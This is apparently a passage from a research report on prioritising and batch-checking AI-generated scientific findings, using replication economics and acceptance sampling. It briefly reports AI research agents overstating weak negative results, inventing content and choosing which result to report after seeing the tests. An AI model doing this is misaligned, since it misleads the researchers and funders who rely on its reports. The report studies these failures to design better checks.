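Ning and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on how the result will be used. Someone who plans to use the winning program needs to know how well that program performs, while someone who plans to build on the idea needs to test fresh implementations of it. The best number of seeds also depends on who checks the programs. If a person had to spend an hour reviewing each new program from the restricted agents, the cost ratio would rise to more than 260, and the formula would give about six seeds per program instead of one.

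## How should priorities change when AI systems produce most findings?

Even well-prioritized checks will fall behind if AI systems produce findings faster than anyone can test them. It is hard to tell how close research is to that point, because researchers don't reliably disclose what AI contributed. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) separates four things that people easily confuse: prose that sounds like AI, an author's statement that she used AI, a substantial AI contribution to the research, and the value of the result.

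The number of preprints has risen. Contaldi (2026) analysed submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, which received a record 40,363 papers in September 2026. Since December 2025, papers outside computer science have run 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics submissions more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 to 8,203. More empirical fields grew less, with astrophysics 9% above trend and quantitative biology 12% below. Contaldi links the surge to AI agents that can carry out long tasks, based on its timing and its pattern across fields. He cannot tell which papers the agents helped to produce or whether the papers are any good. An agent did most of the work on his own paper in under four hours, and he estimates that the analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

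Some projects have deliberately used AI to mass-produce empirical papers. Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers* describes how researchers found 95 signals in financial data that seemed to predict returns, then had a language model write four papers about each, with a different hypothesis every time. The APE project in Zurich has generated 912 economics papers from public data. These examples don't show that AI already produces most empirical papers.

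### How do the papers fare when people check them?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and computing time for experiments. They completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with a second model, it made similar mistakes.

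Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and reported the failures as substantial negative findings, though they did not invent results. These errors still matter for choosing replications, because a funder that replicates only positive findings would never catch them.

*MLReplicate* (2026) had experts assess 45 papers from six research systems and found invented content throughout. The cheapest system did better than the most expensive, so a funder can't use computing cost as a sign of quality. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, reports that APE's papers lose 83% of comparisons with papers from two leading economics journals, although a language model judged those comparisons. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that papers by a system called The AI Scientist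 approach the standard of a conference workshop, but the project's own automated reviewer made that assessment. All these evaluations grade papers instead of testing their claims on new data, so they don't provide a replication rate.

Mathematical results need separate treatment. If a proof is in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step, and nobody has to collect new data. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Errors are harder to catch in a proof written in ordinary prose. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), several AI models checked four published theory papers that contained errors, and none found a true error without substantial human guidance. The growing number of mathematics papers therefore makes more work for referees, but it does not add to the queue for replication.

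### Citations and sample size become weaker guides

New findings from AI systems have no citations, so RVCn cannot rank them. Later citations may not help much either, because AI systems can easily write papers that cite one another.

Sample size also becomes less informative. Suppose an agent has survey data on 10,000 people and tests 20 unrelated outcomes in a few minutes. If none of the effects is real, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. RVCn would treat that result as much less doubtful than an equally cited finding from 100 people, giving it a tenth of the score. But a large sample does not protect against reporting only the significant test out of 20. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) shows how easily one dataset can yield plausible but conflicting hypotheses.

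P-values have the same weakness. Vu and Faridani based their forecasts on research by people. If an agent tests far more false hypotheses than people do, its findings are less likely to replicate than human findings with the same p-value.

### If only 1% of hypotheses are true

Researchers who can run only a few studies a year have to save them for promising ideas. An agent that can run thousands has less reason to be selective, so the base rate may fall. Suppose that it tests 10,000 hypotheses and 1% are true. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it gets 80 true positive findings and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its positive findings are true. The table compares this with the 10% base rate used earlier, assuming that replications have 90% power:

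| | 10% of hypotheses true | 1% of hypotheses true |
|---|---|---|
| Positive findings that are true | 64% | 14% |
| Successes in 100 replications | 59 | 17 |
| Successful replications of false claims | 3% | 26% |
| Expected gain per replication | 0.56V | 0.16V |

At the lower base rate, replicating a randomly chosen claim usually fails and gains less than a third as much as at the higher rate. Even after a success, the claim has only a 74% chance of being true. A second success would raise that to 98%, but the funder would need about 117 replications to find 11 claims that pass twice, or more than ten for each.

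Requiring stronger evidence from the agent that produces the findings may take fewer resources than replicating more of them. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, there would be only about ten false findings, and 89% of positive findings would be true. Keeping 80% power would require samples a little over twice as large, which is feasible for a computer simulation or an online survey but often not for a study of patients. The stricter threshold also works only if the agent reports every test and its data are sound.

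### The optimizer's curse

A funder with thousands of candidate findings will probably score them automatically and replicate those with the highest scores. Those scores will tend to be overestimates, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that 10,000 findings have true priorities averaging 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the funder's scores contain random errors with the same standard deviation. The 20 highest-scoring findings will have an average score of about 95 but an average true priority of only 72. The top 20 from a pool of 100 would have an average score of 70 and an average true priority of 60. The larger pool still provides better findings to replicate, but the average overestimate rises from 10 points to about 22.

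Occasional large scoring errors do more damage when the pool of findings is larger. If one record in 100 wrongly receives the maximum score, a pool of 100 contains about one such record, while a pool of 10,000 contains about 100, five times the number needed to fill all 20 places. Isager and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they ranked brain-imaging studies.

A funder can reduce the problem by scoring the shortlist again with a method that makes different errors. It can also adjust each score towards the average, with larger adjustments for less reliable scores. Suppose finding A scores 80 with a typical error of 5, and finding B scores 90 with a typical error of 20. In the pool just described, the best estimates of their true priorities are 74 and 58, so A should come first.

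AI research systems are subject to the same winner's curse when they choose their own best results, as the winning programs in the experiment by Ning and colleagues showed.

### When many findings share a fault

If one AI system writes 900 papers, it may make the same mistake hundreds of times, whereas 900 researchers writing one paper each would make many different mistakes. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, a single AI agent, Claude Code, generates the ideas, writes the code, runs the analysis and drafts the papers, though other models help to review them. Li reports that 74% of the papers rely mainly on difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares how outcomes changed in places that adopted a policy with how they changed elsewhere. It can mislead if outcomes in the two groups were already following different trends, and a system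 that routinely overlooked this could get hundreds of papers wrong.

Findings from one AI system can share a fault, so replicating a few of them also provides evidence about the rest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious fault. Its findings replicate 20% of the time with the fault and 70% without it, so the forecast for any one finding is 55%. The funder replicates five findings and only one succeeds. The probability of a fault rises to 86%, and the forecast for every unchecked finding falls to 27%. If 900 unrelated authors had produced the findings, five replications would provide much less evidence about the remaining papers.

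The funder should therefore spread its replications across systems and methods, because replicating 50 findings from one system reveals little about another. It should also find out why each failure occurred. If the cause is a bug, someone can search the rest of the system's code for it without collecting new data. Finally, the funder should look for papers that report the same result. The 380 finance papers contain only 95 signals, so 95 replications would cover them all. A successful replication would confirm that a signal predicts returns, but it would not show which of the four explanations was right.

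### Could AI do the checking?

AI agents can already run many reproductions and robustness checks cheaply, which could help when AI produces more findings than people can check, but the agents aren't yet dependable. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI working alone reproduced 37% of results, which they regard as probably a lower bound. People with AI assistance did no better overall than people without it, and detected fewer major errors.

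Better models may close that gap, but many replications require physical work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives the example of materials science, where researchers may need special equipment and a long time to make each sample. It suggests registering plans in advance, sharing protocols and having groups of laboratories replicate together. These measures would not let laboratories keep up with a system that produces thousands of claims, so somebody would still have to choose which claims to replicate.

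### Checking when someone is about to rely on a claim

A funder could treat AI findings like the claims behind draft guidelines, and check them only when somebody is about to rely on them. If people eventually rely on 2% of 10,000 findings, the funder has only 200 candidates to consider. The funder can also work out how much a replication is worth for a particular decision. For the ministry in the earlier example, a claim with a 14% chance of being true would not justify adopting the policy. Because a successful replication would change that decision, the replication would be worth 9.9 to the ministry, which is more than its cost of 8.

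Companies such as Amgen already do something like this with research done by people. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes a similar order of priority for the AI findings people should work to understand, starting with those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse and those that many other findings depend on. The same criteria would suit replication.

It is hard to notice in time which findings other work relies on, because an AI agent can read a finding and build on it within minutes, whereas a hospital takes months to change a treatment. A database could label findings as unchecked and have agents treat anything that depends on them as provisional. When many provisional results depended on one finding, the funder would replicate it. This would work only if agents recorded what they relied on. Even then, a small error that affected thousands of minor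 decisions might never trigger a check.

### Logging every test and rating the system

An agent can record every test it runs, which few human researchers do. A reader who knows that a finding was the best of 20 can judge it accordingly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much such records help a language model find four faults in the work of AI research systems, including choosing which result to report after seeing how the tests came out. The model caught 32% of cases of that fault and wrongly flagged 25% of clean ones when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) also advises checking raw logs and outputs instead of an agent's summaries, after three of its authors' four attempts at automated research failed.

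According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab*, APE already logs its research plans with a timestamp before it analyses the data. The timestamp shows that the plan came before the recorded analysis, but not that nobody had explored the data beforehand. A log is more convincing if an outside archive holds both the data and the record of who has used them.

Funders could also rate each AI system by how often its past findings replicated, and use that rate as a starting forecast for its new findings. Benchmarks such as *MLReplicate* already compare research systems by the quality of their papers. A rating based on replications would be more useful but much more expensive, since a reasonably precise one would take about 100 replications per system. It would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the underlying model.

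### Making producers pay

Someone who generates 575 positive findings can now leave others to pay the full cost of checking them, which would be about $2.9 million at $5,000 per replication. A fee for each submitted finding would give producers a reason to test better ideas and discard weak results themselves. The fees should go into a common fund that chooses the replicators, because producers who hired their own might favour lenient ones. Universities with little money would need exemptions, which large producers might try to exploit.

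Charging producers for replications of AI findings is still mainly a proposal, like the deposits and bounties discussed earlier, but limits on the number of submissions are already in force. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month. Contaldi found no visible drop in volume in the first three weeks. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 papers, already more than the 27,692 it received in all of October 2025. He had expected a modest effect at most, because about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors. A limit also does not distinguish careful papers from careless ones, whereas a fee refunded to producers after a successful replication would favour careful papers.

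### Dividing the budget between targeted and random checks

Research agents also have to decide which ideas deserve more work. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system in which one agent proposes research plans and another carries them out. The system keeps competing plans in a tree and chooses among the branches it has tested with probabilities proportional to

$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

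where Q is a branch's average score so far and r is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose that two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the system would choose the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, it would choose it 94% of the time. It therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on its best ideas later.

On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering known results about AI, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher than AutoResearch, a system that keeps refining one line of work. It made 50.6% fewer attempts, but this did not halve its use of the language model, because both systems had the same budget for running it. Each system ran only once per task, and excluding one task reduces the advantage to about 4%. In a separate test on six programming tasks, with three runs of each, the two systems scored almost the same and PrimeScientist made 24%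 fewer attempts.

PrimeScientist allocates effort to discovery, where only the best result counts, so it can stop exploring near the end. A replication funder needs to keep exploring because it also needs to know about the findings that its score ranks low. Suppose it can replicate 100 of 10,000 findings. It uses 70 replications on the highest-priority findings and draws the other 30 at random from the whole pool. If 17% of the random ones succeed, the funder knows the overall replication rate to within about 13 percentage points. The random replications also help show whether the score still works.

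The funder should choose a larger share of its checks at random when it knows little about a system. It might start with half, reduce the share as results come in, and raise it again when the developer releases a new model. Thirty random checks among 10,000 findings give each finding only a 0.3% chance of selection, which is too low to deter anyone unless a failed check has consequences for the whole batch the finding came from.

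*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes directing scarce human checks towards work that is uncertain, consequential or neglected. Including neglected work would help cover findings that other scores miss. But somebody has to define neglect, and producers who know the definition can keep their findings from being classed as neglected, so the funder should also choose some findings to check at random. Britain's tax authority already combines random and targeted audits.

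## Can AI-generated findings be accepted or rejected in batches?

A random check is more useful if its result also decides what happens to the unchecked findings. Factories have used this approach, called acceptance sampling, for about a century. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch of parts, then accepts or rejects the whole batch. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories to protect buyers at the lowest inspection cost. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by the US standards agency NIST, the US military first used the method to test bullets in the Second World War, because firing every bullet would have left none to ship.

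### How a sampling plan works

The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective. If a share p of the batch is defective and the sample is a small part of it, the probability of acceptance is

$$P_a = \sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Plotting this probability against the defect rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. Here are some points on the curves for three plans:

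| Defect rate | 20 checks, no defects allowed | 20 checks, one allowed | 59 checks, none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 0.2% |

A batch with a 5% defect rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of producing 59 clean checks in a row. An inspector who gets 59 can therefore rule out a defect rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. But an inspector who requires 59 clean checks would also reject nearly half of the batches with a defect rate of only 1%.

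Checking a larger sample and allowing a few defects in it can reduce the total number of checks. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the example of a batch of 1,000 parts, where the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 3% defects. Inspectors can check 75 parts and allow no defects, or check 170 and allow up to two. If the usual defect rate is 0.45%, they wrongly reject 29% of batches with the smaller sample and 4% with the larger one. Inspectors check every part in a rejected batch, so the smaller sample leads to an average of 340 checks per batch, and the larger one to 205.

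### When true findings fail their replications

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never miss a defect, and their calculations also leave no room for false alarms. Replications make both mistakes. If a is the chance that a true finding fails and b the chance that a false one succeeds, the expected share of failures is

$$p' = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

*Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) calls p′ the apparent defect rate. It replaces p in the acceptance formula. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a is 10% and b is 5%. Even a batch with no false findings then has an apparent defect rate of 10%, so it would pass a plan of 20 replications with no failures allowed only 12% of the time.

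Raising the power to 99% would increase that chance to 82%, but each replication would need about 75% more participants. Running more replications without allowing any failures would lower the chance. The funder has to allow some failures, and then has to replicate more findings from each batch to tell good batches from bad ones.

Suppose that the funder wants to accept most batches in which 10% of the findings are false and reject most of those in which 30% are. In 60 replications, it should expect about 11 failures from the first kind of batch and 21 from the second, so it could allow up to 16. The table compares this plan with two smaller ones:

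| False findings in the batch | 20 replications, no failures allowed | 20 replications, 7 allowed | 60 replications, 16 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 2% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | under 1% | 85% | 54% |
| 30% | under 1% | 58% | 10% |
| 50% | under 1% | 9% | under 1% |

At $5,000 per replication, the largest plan would cost $300,000. Replicating a whole batch of 1,000 findings would cost $5 million.

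The limits of 10% and 30% would suit people who lose four times as much from a false finding as they gain from a true one, because they break even when 20% of findings are false. These limits would be too strict for the ministry in the earlier example, which should act on any claim with more than a 37.5% chance of being true.

The plan depends heavily on the assumed power. If true effects are smaller than the replicators expect and the real power is 65%, a batch with no false findings will pass only 11% of the time. Maisano and colleagues suggest estimating inspectors' error rates on items whose true condition is known. A funder could do the same by giving its replicators some well-established effects and some made-up ones, without saying which are which.

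Having several laboratories replicate each finding can also reduce errors. If three laboratories try and the majority decides, a true finding fails 2.8% of the time, provided that the laboratories make independent mistakes. If all three have to succeed, it fails 27% of the time. But for judging a batch, it is better to test more findings than to repeat the same ones. With three laboratories on each of 20 findings and five failures allowed, a batch with 30% false findings would pass 35% of the time. Spreading the 60 replications over 60 different findings would reduce that to 10%, with almost the same chance of accepting a good batch.

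### Stopping early

The funder doesn't have to finish all 60 replications if the first few give a clear answer. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a method for deciding after each observation whether to accept, reject or continue. For the 60-replication plan, the funder would calculate how much more probable the results so far are if 30% of the findings are false than if 10% are:

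$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.355}{0.185}\right)^{\text{failures}}\left(\frac{0.645}{0.815}\right)^{\text{successes}}$$

Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.92, and each success multiplies it by about 0.79. If the funder is willing to reject 5% of the good batches and accept 10% of the bad ones, it should reject the batch when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and accept it when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The funder would accept the batch if the first ten results were all successes, or reject it if the first five were all failures.

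Either kind of batch would need roughly 30 replications on average, half as many as the fixed plan. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average in those two cases. Very bad batches need even fewer. If the funder received the 575 positive findings from the earlier example, about 86% of them false, it could usually reject the batch after six or seven replications, but it would also reject 80 true findings.

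Running 30 replications one at a time would take more than seven years if each took three months. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* makes the same objection to taking even a second sample when tests are slow, although its example is food tests that take two or three days. A funder could compromise by running 30 replications at once and another 30 only if the result is unclear. Checking one finding at a time is practical for computer experiments that take a few hours to repeat.

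### What happens to a rejected batch?

In Dodge and Romig's method, inspectors check everything left in a rejected batch and repair or replace the defective parts. If N is the batch size, the average number of checks is

$$n + (1-P_a)(N-n)$$

For a batch of 1,000 findings, the 60-replication plan requires an average of about 99 replications if 10% of the findings are false and about 910 if 30% are. A factory can afford to check every item in a rejected batch if most of its batches are good, but a research funder probably can't, because a single rejected batch would require another 940 replications, which would cost $4.7 million at $5,000 each.

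Full replication would not remove every false finding either. In a batch of 1,000 with 300 false findings, 15 of the false ones would probably pass, and 70 of the 700 true ones would fail. Factory inspectors make the same two kinds of error. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) shows that false alarms add to inspectors' work because more batches are rejected, while missed defects let more faulty parts through.

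A funder could instead return the batch to its producer and label the findings as unverified until the producer has improved them, for example by retesting each one on new data at a stricter threshold. If the producer sends back the same findings, the funder should not just draw another sample. A batch in which 30% of findings are false has a 10% chance of passing each time, so a producer who submitted it five times would have about a 40% chance of getting it accepted. To prevent this, the funder could keep a record of submitted findings and add earlier failures to those found in the new sample.

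### Fewer checks for producers with good records

Dodge wrote in 1942, in a passage NIST quotes, that inspectors should check more when a characteristic is important and less when past inspections have found good quality. Later standards turned this into rules. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the American standard's numbers for a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 items when the buyer tolerates 1.5% defects:

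| Level of inspection | Items checked | Defects allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 |
| Reduced | 50 | 2 |

Inspectors switch to tightened inspection after too many rejected batches and can switch to reduced inspection after a run of good ones. The chapter suggests that this also encourages suppliers to improve, since rejected batches are expensive for them.

A research funder could start every producer on a full plan of 60 replications per batch, then move those with several accepted batches to a smaller plan of 20 that allows seven failures. But if a producer's rate of false findings rose from 10% to 30%, its next batch would have a 58% chance of passing the smaller plan, compared with 10% under the full plan. Three such batches in a row would have a one-in-five chance of all passing the smaller plan. A change of model could cause such a rise suddenly, so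 the funder should return to the full plan after every change. It should also use the full plan for any producer with no record, so that one with a bad record gains nothing by returning under a new name.

### What counts as one batch?

Dodge and Romig wanted a batch to contain items from a common source, made under the same essential conditions. For AI-generated findings, that would mean one version of one system, using the same instructions and the same kind of data and method. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) converted an AI reviewer's comments on agent-written papers into decisions to accept or reject. The acceptance rate was 41% for Claude Code, 13% for Codex and 5% for Kimi Code, with 39 papers from each. Nobody replicated the papers' findings, but the differences suggest that findings from different systems should not share a batch.

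Mixing sources can hide bad work. Suppose a producer adds 100 findings, half of them false, to 900 findings of which only 10% are false. The combined batch is 14% false, so it passes the 60-replication plan 85% of the time. The 100 findings would almost never pass if submitted separately. Mixing can also cause good findings to be rejected along with bad ones, because a batch drawn equally from these two sources would fail 90% of the time.

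Funders have a financial reason to accept large, mixed batches anyway. A sample of 60 distinguishes a 10% failure rate from a 30% one about as well in a batch of 10,000 as in one of 1,000, so checking the larger batch costs a tenth as much per finding. Funders could require producers to label each finding with the system version, method and data behind it, and then form the batches themselves.

A random sample is still valid if findings from one system share a fault, because the chance of acceptance depends only on how many findings in the batch are false. Shared mistakes among the replicators are more serious. If one laboratory runs all 60 replications and misunderstands a method used in all of them, it could reject a good batch.

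### Keeping the draw unpredictable

A sample reveals little about a batch if the producer knows in advance which findings will be sampled, because she could check those carefully and neglect the rest. Dodge and Romig describe drawing numbered chips from a mixing bowl to choose a sample at random. With digital records, a computer can do the same, but anyone who knows the starting number for its random number generator can work out the draw in advance. The producer should therefore submit a final list of findings before the funder chooses that number.

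*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for language models, checked its automated search for relevant papers in a similar order. It first froze the search results, then drew random samples using fixed random seeds so that others could repeat the draw.

The funder also has to replicate the findings it draws, because otherwise a producer could learn to put weak claims in studies that are hard to repeat. The funder should put findings that nobody can feasibly replicate in a separate group and leave them unverified.

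### A dangerous claim in an accepted batch

Acceptance sampling counts every defect equally. Suppose one finding in a batch of 1,000 is a false claim about a safe drug dose. A sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. Even if it is sampled and fails to replicate, the funder will still accept the batch if no more than 15 others fail. The funder should at least flag the findings that failed, but these probably won't include the dangerous one.

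Raising the sample size does not help much, because the funder would have to draw 950 of the 1,000 findings for a 95% chance of including that claim. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse a similar problem for AI-written summaries and reports, where a few false claims can make the whole document unreliable. If r is the chance that a document is reliable before anyone checks it, and q the chance that an unreliable one passes a partial check, then

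$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,q}$$

Suppose a document has a 50% chance of being reliable before any claims are checked (r = 50%), and an unreliable document contains two false claims. If a document has ten claims and a reader checks five without finding an error, the chance that it is reliable rises to 82%. If it has 80 claims, the same five checks raise the chance to only 53%. Reaching at least 80% takes five error-free checks in the ten-claim document and 40 in the 80-claim document.

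The number of checks grows with the document's length here because the reader cannot tolerate even two false claims at any length. A funder that can tolerate a fixed share of false findings needs roughly the same sample size for any large batch. Bańka and Chudziak tested their model on collections of claims whose truth was already known, and assumed perfect checking. Their experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well partial checks work on real AI output.

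Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may be unsuitable for vitally important characteristics when inspectors can check every item. A funder should likewise set aside the most consequential claims before sampling and replicate each one. Other claims in an accepted batch may still need replication before someone relies on them.

### Has anyone tried it?

There appears to be no published trial in which a funder or journal accepted or rejected a batch of AI-generated findings by replicating a random sample, and no detailed plan for doing so. The closest practical proposal is tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a blog post about code and documents written by AI agents. It treats the output of one workflow as a batch and recommends that people review everything in a rejected batch. It also suggests different error-rate limits for different work, such as 4% for cosmetic faults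 in documentation and 0.1% for wrong decisions about refunds.

The post does not test the idea. Code is also easier to inspect than a scientific finding, because a reviewer can read it without collecting new data. Replication could not enforce a limit as strict as 0.1%, because even perfect checks would need about 3,000 results without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

Researchers have used random samples to check AI systems that help with literature reviews. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used a language model to help decide which papers to include. A second person independently repeated samples of these decisions and agreed with the model on 91% of 322 based on titles and abstracts, and on 80% of 186 based on full texts. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) similarly checked 368 of 8,482 decisions. A funder would also need to know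 how often people agree with the model before setting a limit, but these samples did not test whether any scientific finding was true.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* also shows that a clean sample from a very large batch can miss many errors. Its author checked 200 of the 980,323 records that an automated filter had excluded and found none that belonged in the survey. Even if those 200 had been a simple random sample, up to about 1.5% of the records, or more than 14,000 papers, could still have belonged there.

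A first trial of batch decisions could use findings from computer experiments, which are relatively cheap to repeat. The organisers could accept or reject each batch after replicating a sample of its findings, then replicate the rest to see how often they had decided correctly.
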